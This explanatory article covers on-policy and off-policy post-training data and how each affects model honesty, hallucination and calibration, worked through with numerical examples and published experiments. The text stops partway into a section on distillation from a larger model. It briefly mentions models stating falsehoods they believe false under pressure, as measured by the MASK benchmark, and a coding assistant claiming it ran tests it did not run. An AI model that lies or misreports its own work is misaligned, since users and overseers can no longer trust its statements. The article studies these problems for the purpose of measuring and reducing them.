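# On-policy and off-policy data in post-training and their effect on model honesty

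## On-policy data, off-policy data and the measurement of honesty

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers build these models in stages, and *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 Thinking Machines article by Kevin Lu, distinguishes three. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model language, general reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds specialist material, such as code or medical databases. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or solving a maths problem step by step.

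Post-training uses example answers, which a developer can get from hired writers, a stronger model, or the model being trained. Researchers disagree about whether this choice makes a model more prone to hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A "policy" is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. For a language model, the next action is the next token, and the policy is the current model.

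On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model in training. Off-policy data is training text from any other source: people, another model, or an older version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction as its main division of the field, ahead of the mathematical form of the training objective, because the source of the text determines which partial texts the model practises continuing. A stronger model's worked solution shows that model's intermediate steps, but not the mistake the learner would have made at line three, so it doesn't show the learner how to continue after that mistake.

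The strict definition of on-policy data is hard to meet because every update changes the model, so an answer generated an hour ago came from a slightly different one. Song and Zheng (2026) count such answers as off-policy in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. They add that regrading an old answer does not make it on-policy, since the answer still passes through situations that the current model may no longer get into. Training systems that generate answers in large batches accept some lag between generating an answer and training on it, so in practice "on-policy" is a matter of degree.

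The terms offline and online are easily confused with off-policy and on-policy. Offline training uses a fixed collection of text, whereas online training keeps adding new text. A stronger model that writes fresh answers every day provides online, off-policy data. A stored set of the learner's own answers is offline, and it starts on-policy but becomes off-policy as the learner changes. Lu demonstrated this drift by having an open model, Qwen3-32B, answer prompts from a public instruction dataset, then fine-tuning it on those same answers, unedited. The average update from such data should be zero, yet scores on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. Lu's tentative explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model and the remaining answers are no longer on-policy.

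### From borrowed text to the model's own

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on outside answers sits at the external end of the scale. A person or a stronger model, the teacher, writes the whole answer, and each update raises the probability of every token in it, given the tokens before. In *Lecture 7* of an online course on post-training, Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT. People in the field often call SFT on a stronger model's answers "distillation". In its older technical sense, the word means training a student model to match the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, which carries more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

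Models can also be trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, usually from a fixed collection written by whichever models or people were available, and a human or model judge marks the better one. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs one to ten dollars or more, and a model's judgement less than a cent. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against the probabilities the model assigned before this training began. The method becomes on-policy if the current model writes both answers and the judge compares them during training.

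In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a check, such as a known final result or a set of software tests, supplies the training signal by discarding the answers that fail. SFT then trains the model on the remaining answers, with the same objective it uses for human-written ones. The data is on-policy at the first update and becomes increasingly off-policy as the model changes, unless the developer samples again.

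In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. These probabilities are the student's training target. Lu illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen model, treated it as arithmetic. The larger teacher, which solves the problem correctly, heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. A teacher's probabilities measure what it would have written at that point, not whether the statement is true.

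Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is at the far end. The model writes every attempt, and an automatic correctness check gives each whole attempt a single reward. The feedback is therefore sparse. In Lu's example, a student that gets a sum wrong learns only that "21" was a bad answer, not whether the error was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

Training data can fall between fully on-policy and fully off-policy. GKD, a distillation method that Song and Zheng describe, has a setting for the fraction of training text that the student writes. How on-policy the data is doesn't indicate how much outside influence reaches the model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes none of the text but still influences every token, while an RLVR check may only mark an answer right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat distillation as either on-policy or off-policy,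 depending on whose text the teacher's targets are applied to.

### Three procedures called self-distillation

The scale helps clarify a word that papers use for at least three different procedures. Results for one procedure are weak evidence about the others.

"Self-distillation" sometimes just means rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses the term for a step in which a model writes its own reasoning on maths and trivia questions, then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) calls the same idea "rejection-sampling self-distillation" in code generation. Variants change the filter. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) drops the correctness check and trains on one raw answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removing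 only empty responses and one-line stubs. It samples those answers with altered settings for randomness and for cutting off unlikely tokens, so the text differs slightly from the model's ordinary output.

Elsewhere the word means snapshot anchoring: fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first train a model for one pass on factual questions that it can already answer, then freeze a copy. Training continues on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts, with the objective

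total loss = SFT loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (they use 1). The questions and answers derive from Wikipedia, so the training text is entirely off-policy. The copy contributes only a restraint on how far the predictions may drift. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that one could equally describe this as a standard regularization penalty, and keep the name for continuity with earlier work on forgetting in neural networks.

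The newest usage is informed self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student model answer a question without extra information. The teacher, a second copy whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives the question, an expert's demonstration and the student's answer. The student is then trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. The method depends on the extra information improving the model's answers. In one test, which involved choosing the right software call for a user's request, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of cases unaided and 100% with the appropriate demonstration in its prompt.

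*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior* (2026) explains the term "on-policy self-distillation". The method is on-policy because the feedback applies to text from the current student. It is self-distillation because the student and teacher start from the same model, so the teacher's advantage comes from the information it is given, not from its size. Outside data still enters through the teacher's prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) uses this fact to compare SFT and informed self-distillation on exactly the same worked solutions. SFT trains the model to reproduce the solutions, while self-distillation only shows them to the teacher.

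### Forward and reverse KL

All forms of distillation need a number for how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)],

summed over every answer a. It is zero when P and Q agree, and swapping them changes its value. Forward KL puts the teacher in the place of P, and reverse KL puts the student there.

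Suppose a teacher model and a student model are asked when a bridge opened, and the only possible answers are 1912 and 1913. The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. The student gives 0.99 to 1912 and 0.01 to 1913.

- Forward KL: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61.
- Reverse KL: 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.68 − 0.04, or about 0.64.

If the teacher is instead nearly sure of 1912 and the student is undecided, forward KL becomes 0.64 and reverse KL 1.61. Forward KL is large when the student gives low probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher, and reverse KL is large when the student gives high probability to an answer that is unlikely under the teacher. A student that has turned its teacher's doubt into near-certainty therefore incurs less than half the penalty under reverse KL that it would under forward KL. Both are zero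 when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot do so, as Song and Zheng point out.

Lambert shows that SFT on a teacher's answers minimizes forward KL, because the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher and so stays constant during training. On-policy distillation more often minimizes reverse KL, which is easy to estimate from the student's own samples, but it can also use forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice, on text that the student had written. An experiment that changes both who wrote the text and the direction of the KL cannot show which change caused the result.

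### What counts as honesty

Definitions of honesty for language models differ on whether a sincere mistake counts as a failure of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, which is stating something the system assesses to be false, from incompetence, which is stating a falsehood it assesses to be true. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) instead includes factual accuracy and readiness to admit limitations in its definition of honesty. The narrow definition does not cover a model that is sincerely and confidently wrong, while the broad one does not distinguish ignorance from lying. Using four separate measurements avoids having to choose between the definitions.

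Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct. Abstention is whether a model declines to answer, or says that it does not know, when it does not know the answer. It should be tested on questions the model can answer as well as on those it can't, because a model that declines everything never states a falsehood but is useless. The fourth measurement is whether a model reports truthfully on its own conduct. For example, a coding assistant may say that it ran the tests when it did not, which can be checked against the log of its actions.

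*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed test of the gap between what a model says under pressure and what it would otherwise say. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for example by requesting a press release that would look better if the fact were otherwise. The test also asks the model about the fact three times with neutral prompts and treats the consistent answer as its belief. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, whether or not it is true, while a belief that contradicts the truth counts as inaccurate. Across 27 models, those built with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the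 test covers facts about the world, so it bears only indirectly on how models describe their own actions.

A model can become more accurate while abstaining less and making more false statements, so measuring accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. After further training, it gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. Its accuracy has risen by ten points, but its false statements have more than tripled. Among the questions it did not answer correctly, the share it got wrong rather than declined has risen from one in five to seven in eight.

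Accuracy and hallucination rate also diverge in current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall across several professional fields, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is tiny by current standards. A model that small cannot answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the ones it would have gotten wrong.

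### Ten answers and four numbers

The standard measure of calibration can mislead. For example, a model might answer ten questions and state its confidence in each answer. It gives 90% confidence for five answers, three of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right.

Accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. In the first group, confidence was 90% and accuracy was 60%, a gap of 0.30. In the second, confidence was 60% and accuracy was 40%, a gap of 0.20. Each group contains half the answers, so ECE is 0.25.

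The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The ten terms sum to 3.05, so the score is 0.305.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong one in 4, and the other 12 are ties, the ties add 6 and AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25, or 0.60. An AUROC of 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

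Now suppose the model improves at the task, so that four of the five answers in each group are right, but its stated confidences don't change.

| | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| After | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.50 |

The model was overconfident, and its accuracy rose towards its stated confidence. This reduced ECE by two fifths, although the model learned nothing about its own reliability. The Brier score also improved, since it depends partly on accuracy. Only AUROC got worse, because answers given with 90% confidence are now no more likely to be right than answers given with 60% confidence.

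Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3-4B, on seven benchmarks. DPO raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.3% and lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.117, but AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785. Reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 80.6% and ECE to 0.135, and AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.809. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE to the gain in accuracy, which "mechanically" narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

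*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes other weaknesses of ECE. A model can get an ECE of 0 by stating its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer. In the "before" case, that means saying 50% every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. A model that said 60% for the first group and 40% for the second would also have an ECE of 0, but would be more informative. The Brier score slightly favours the second model, at 0.24 against 0.25. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Putting all ten "after" answers into a single group lowers it from 0.15 to 0.05, because the overconfidence at 90% partly cancels the underconfidence at 60%. An ECE figure reported without accuracy, discrimination and the grouping method is weak evidence about honesty.

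Calibration results would matter most in reports on new models, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Confidence in words and confidence in probabilities

The confidences in the example were stated in words, which is what a user sees. A model also has an implicit confidence, which is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. One can read this directly for a multiple-choice question, but for longer answers the product of the token probabilities reflects doubt about the phrasing as well as the facts. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Hedging and refusing are also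 signals, and readers act on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have reliable token probabilities and unreliable verbal confidence, or the reverse.

A model's stated confidence is text, and training shapes it as it shapes any other text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) splits every response into an answer segment and a confidence segment, such as "Confidence: 0.85". A model trained only on answers ending in "Confidence: 0.95" would learn to write that phrase regardless of how likely its answer was to be right.

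*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shows that a model's stated confidence can differ widely from the information inside the model. The study fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal activity between its reasoning and its answer. On factual questions, the probe's estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 5 and 38 times lower than the model's stated confidence. The study then replaced the stated confidence in the model's own sampled responses with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the model on the result. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut ECE on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer, and was little better than a majority vote at identifying which of several sampled answers to the same question was right.

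## The case for training on a model's own answers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known argument against imitating a teacher in an April 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to the technology site The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as containing a store of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers out of that store. A training example that uses a fact the model already has teaches it to retrieve facts and state them, but an example that uses a missing fact teaches it to state an answer that isn't in its store, even if the teacher's answer is true.

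Whoever writes the training answers usually can't tell which facts the student model has learned. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, a popular method at the time, would learn to hallucinate more often as they learned to follow instructions. Conversely, a teacher that writes "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered trains the student to withhold answers it could give.

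### One known fact and one unknown fact

Schulman's two examples were the genre of *Star Wars* and the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Suppose the student knows the first but not the second, and treat each possible answer as a single unit. The probabilities below are invented. The last two rows follow from them because each SFT step raises the score of the teacher's answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's probability.

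| | Genre of *Star Wars* | Title of the Han Solo film |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability for the teacher's answer | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Student's probability for "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Student's probability for all wrong answers | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| SFT loss, −ln(p) | 0.11 | 3.91 |
| Upward push on the teacher's answer | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Downward push on "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Training on the fact the student already knows barely changes it. Training on the fact it doesn't know pushes it about ten times as hard towards the teacher's answer and thirty times as hard away from admitting ignorance, even though admitting ignorance would be honest.

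Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguished two things a model could learn from the second example. It could memorize that the film is called *Solo*, which is harmless but doesn't help it answer other questions. Or it could learn to give a plausible title whenever it doesn't know the real one. Developers fine-tune models because they want them to generalize, but generalizing from this example makes the problem worse.

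When the student writes the training answers, about 30 of its 100 answers to the Han Solo question are "I don't know", 68 name a wrong film and two correctly name *Solo*. Training on all 100 would, on average, leave its behaviour unchanged. A filter that discards false statements leaves the 30 admissions of ignorance and the two lucky guesses, so training favours abstention. A stricter filter that keeps only correct answers nearly removes the question from the dataset. Filtering is essential in both cases because training on the model's own wrong guesses teaches it to guess as much as training on a teacher's unfamiliar facts does.

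Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, where made-up answers tend to earn low scores. Neither concluded that developers should fine-tune on a model's own answers, but fine-tuning on filtered samples of those answers applies their diagnosis with a simpler method.

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. It holds if the model generalizes from unfamiliar examples instead of memorizing them, and only experiments can show how much it does each. A commenter on the essay pointed out that in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, models fine-tuned on human demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and the versions that then went through reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the difference from the reinforcement learning versions appeared only in the largest model. The InstructGPT result shows that imitation can reduce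 hallucination overall, but not how the same models would have behaved after training on familiar facts alone.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To tell whether a model knew the answer to a question, they took questions derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each one using ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question, and used these to sort the questions into four groups.

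| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
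| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned the whole training set, and the unknown facts lowered its test accuracy in proportion to their share of the data.

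A straight line fitted the relationship well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the others, the formula gives 40.6%. Learning the unknown half brings accuracy down to 36.4%, slightly below where the line starts. The line explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar one, with smaller coefficients, explains 95% on kinds of question that never appeared in training. Learning where an obscure town is located can therefore go with more errors about who founded a company.

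The model also got worse at answering questions about facts it had known well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. This fits Schulman's account, since a model that has learned to guess may guess even when it could recall the answer. The drop could also happen because new facts interfere with stored ones, without the model learning to guess.

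Accuracy was highest after training on maybe-known facts (43.6%, against 40.5% for highly known ones), mainly because the model got better at questions about other maybe-known facts. A developer who kept only the answers a model always gets right would lose this benefit.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. The relabelled model answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, but it also cut right answers from 43% to about 36%. The relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered held steady through 50 passes over the training data, while the ordinary model's fell to 38.8%.

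All the training answers in this experiment came from Wikidata. The experiment varied how familiar the facts were, but not who wrote the answers. It therefore supports the first half of the case for a model's own answers, that unfamiliar facts do harm, but doesn't test whether the source of the answers matters. A developer could follow Gekhman and colleagues' advice using only off-policy text, as long as the student already knew the facts in it. The experiment also covered only one model and one-line answers.

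### The same model with and without a search tool

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) varied the source of the training answers. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, to write short biographies. One set of training biographies came from the model itself, and the other came from a teacher, which was the same model with relevant documents supplied by a search tool. Because the two had identical weights, the teacher had more facts available but was no better at writing or reasoning. The researchers trained on biographies of 500 people and tested on 183 others, using an automatic scorer that splits each biography into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.

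| Llama-2 7B | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with search | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the search-equipped model's biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies on both sides | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
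| DPO, search-equipped preferred over own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The search-equipped teacher was far more accurate than the student, yet training the student on the teacher's biographies produced a less accurate model than training it on its own unfiltered answers. The gap between the two SFT models was only 2.2 points, however, and both were slightly less accurate than the student was before fine-tuning.

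The effect is much larger for DPO on preference pairs. In the first version, Lin and colleagues followed a method from Tian and colleagues (2024), in which the student wrote several biographies and the factuality scorer picked the best and worst as the pair. In the second, the search-equipped model's biography was always preferred and the student's own was always rejected. The first version improved accuracy, but the second reduced it. After the second, the student's biographies grew from about 37 claims to about 48 and contained fewer correct claims than before.

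The difference arises partly because the two kinds of pair reward different things. When both answers come from the student, they differ mostly in how many claims are right. When the preferred answer always comes from the search-equipped model, training also rewards every other difference between the two sources, including how much specific detail their answers contain. The student can learn to give that much detail, but it has no documents to draw it from. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the harm comes from unfamiliar facts and how much from a badly designed comparison.

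Lin and colleagues applied the idea to general instruction-following with Llama-2 70B. After SFT on 3,200 human-written responses, the model's biographies were 44.7% correct. Replacing those responses with the model's own raised the figure to 48.5%, but the resulting model won only 48.1% of comparisons with the human-trained version on a general test of instruction-following. The best compromise was to train on the model's own answers for factual requests and human answers for everything else, such as stories. That model's biographies were 49.5% correct, and it won 51.2% of comparisons with the human-trained version. On a third test, made up of knowledge-heavy instructions, the human-trained model was level with it or slightly ahead (54.4% against 54.2%), so the benefit varied with the task.

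In the next stage of the same experiment, Lin and colleagues applied DPO to pairs of answers that the 70B model had written itself, with the preferred answers selected for helpfulness. Wrong claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, which shows that using a model's own text gives little protection against false claims when the preferred answers aren't selected for factuality. Adding pairs that were selected for factuality made the increase smaller. The full recipe, with the mixed SFT data and both kinds of pair, produced 28.5 wrong claims per biography and slightly more correct ones than the standard recipe (25.9 against 24.6).

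### Preference pairs about images

Two 2025 projects tested preference pairs in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Both start from a mathematical property of DPO. The ideal result of its training objective is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β at 0.1, an answer whose reward is one point higher than a rival's gains a factor of about 22,000. If it began a thousand times less likely than the rival, it ends up 22 times more likely. If it began a billion times less likely, as a teacher's carefully worded paragraph easily might, the rival still wins by about 45,000 to one. This reason for preferring a model's own answers has nothing to do with missing facts, since it would apply equally to a paragraph of familiar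 facts in unfamiliar words.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, conclude that DPO can never teach a model an answer to which it initially gives almost no probability. They therefore had GPT-4V, a stronger OpenAI model, correct the student's descriptions, and fine-tuned the student on those corrections and on reference answers before running DPO. They call the corrections "on-policy" after fine-tuning because the student now gives them a reasonable probability. By the usual definition, the corrections are still off-policy because GPT-4V rewrote the text.

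On the AMBER benchmark, 34.7% of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's descriptions contained hallucinations. DPO alone reduced this to 22.6%, so the model did learn a good deal from answers said to be unlearnable. Fine-tuning alone reached 23.2%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reached 11.6%, although the descriptions then covered slightly fewer of the objects in the picture (47.9% against 51.6%). The experiment is good evidence for preparing a model before DPO but weak evidence for training it on its own answers, because outside text supplied the preferred answer in every pair, and fine-tuning alone on that text cut hallucinations by a third.

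That success is consistent with Schulman's argument, which concerns facts a model must recall. Goldberg separates questions that require recall from requests to work from a supplied text. A picture is similar to a supplied text because the student can look at it, so a correction about the number of chairs in a room needn't contain information the student can't get from the picture.

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared sources of preferred responses more directly. After a first round of DPO on reference answers, their LLaVA model wrote five responses to each prompt. A separately trained classifier with access to the correct answer picked the best response as preferred and the worst as rejected. For the comparison, Yu and colleagues replaced only the preferred response with the reference answer.

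| Preferred answers in the second round | Hallucination rate, Object HalBench | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Reference answers | 24.3% | 48% |
| Own answers, filtered | 13.7% | 34% |
| Own answers, no filtering of prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

The model's own filtered answers worked best on both tests. The last row includes prompts where all five responses were clean and prompts where all five contained hallucinations, so some "preferred" answers were false. Training on this data made the model worse on MMHal-Bench than it was before the second round, and much worse than training on reference answers did. The model's own text beat outside text only when it had been checked by something with access to the truth.

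### Wikipedia against the model's own claims

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does more than any of these experiments to separate the effect of who wrote the training text from the effect of filtering it. It tested three models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2) on writing biographies, summarizing the plots of books and films, and defining medical terms. It compared training on "gold" text from Wikipedia with training on the model's own output, sampled ten times per topic.

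The researchers split the text into single claims and filtered these in one of two ways. The external filter kept a claim if a checking model found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter was a probe that uses the model's activity while it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true. They trained each probe on 151 to 250 separate topics, using the external filter's results as labels. Llama 3 8B then merged the surviving claims into fluent text. If a document had no claims left, they replaced it with a refusal. The resulting text is technically off-policy because Llama 3 supplied the final wording, although the choice of facts came from the student.

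Longer answers tend to contain more errors, so the researchers also cut all versions of a training document to the same number of claims. As a control, they kept a random selection of claims from the model's own text. The table gives the percentage of claims that the checking model marked correct in answers about new topics.

| Task and model | No fine-tuning | Gold | Gold, probe filter | Own, random filter | Own, external filter | Own, probe filter |
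|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
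| Medical, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical, Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

(One cell is empty because the probe rejected every gold claim.)

Training on the model's own text with the probe filter gave the best result in all nine rows, though by only a tenth of a point in one. Training on gold text made two models worse at summarizing plots than they were before fine-tuning.

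The third column matters most for Schulman's argument. Every claim in the gold text was assumed to be true, so the probe could not improve it by removing errors. It could only remove true claims that the model did not internally represent as true. Removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points, as expected if unfamiliar facts do the harm. Developers can get this gain without using the model's own answers, but training on those answers with the same filter raised accuracy by a further 5 to 22 points.

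The random control makes authorship look less important. Own text with randomly chosen claims beat gold in only six of the nine rows, and one of those wins is doubtful. The Mistral model trained on random plot claims refused two thirds of requests, against 30% for the gold version, and accuracy is measured only on the claims a model makes. On medical terms, gold beat random own text by 16 points for Mistral and 8 for Llama-2. But the random text must have been full of errors, given how inaccurate the models were before fine-tuning, so even these mixed results against Wikipedia text are striking.

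The gold models were also at a disadvantage because they trained for ten times as many steps on a dataset with a tenth as many documents. Gekhman and colleagues had found that unfamiliar facts harm a model after many repetitions, so a shorter run might have narrowed the gap.

The models trained on their own answers were more accurate than the original models but gave much less information. Mistral's average biography shrank from about 63 claims (19 correct, 44 wrong) to about 10 (8 correct, 2 or 3 wrong), and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the reader needs the biographies for, since accuracy rose from 29.6% to 76.6% but more than half the correct claims were lost. The comparison with gold is stronger evidence, because the gold-trained Mistral model wrote equally short biographies and refused nearly as often (27%), but still made about twice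 as many false claims.

Shorter answers can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers tested the biography-trained Mistral model on plots, its summaries contained as many claims as the original model's and it refused only 2.5% of the time, yet accuracy rose from 13.6% to 59.7%. The external filter reached almost the same accuracy on this test (58.8%), and there was no gold version to compare with.

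On the model's own text, the probe beat the external filter by about five points on average, even though the external filter left fewer errors in the training data. The reason is less clear. The researchers attribute the advantage to the probe selecting what the model believes. But they also found that claims accepted only by the probe were shorter and less detailed than those accepted only by the external filter. A model that learns to write "she was a politician" instead of "she represented Leeds from 1987" will make fewer mistakes without any gain in self-knowledge, so either the selection of believed claims or the loss of detail could explain the advantage.

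### Learning from a larger model

When developers don't train on a model's own answers, they usually use answers from a larger model rather than Wikipedia, as in Schulman's prediction about models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this prediction with two versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a large set of trivia questions. The training target was the correct answer for questions the model got right and "I don't know" for the rest. Wee and Baghdadi then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset and tested it on about 17,500 new questions after each of five passes through the data.

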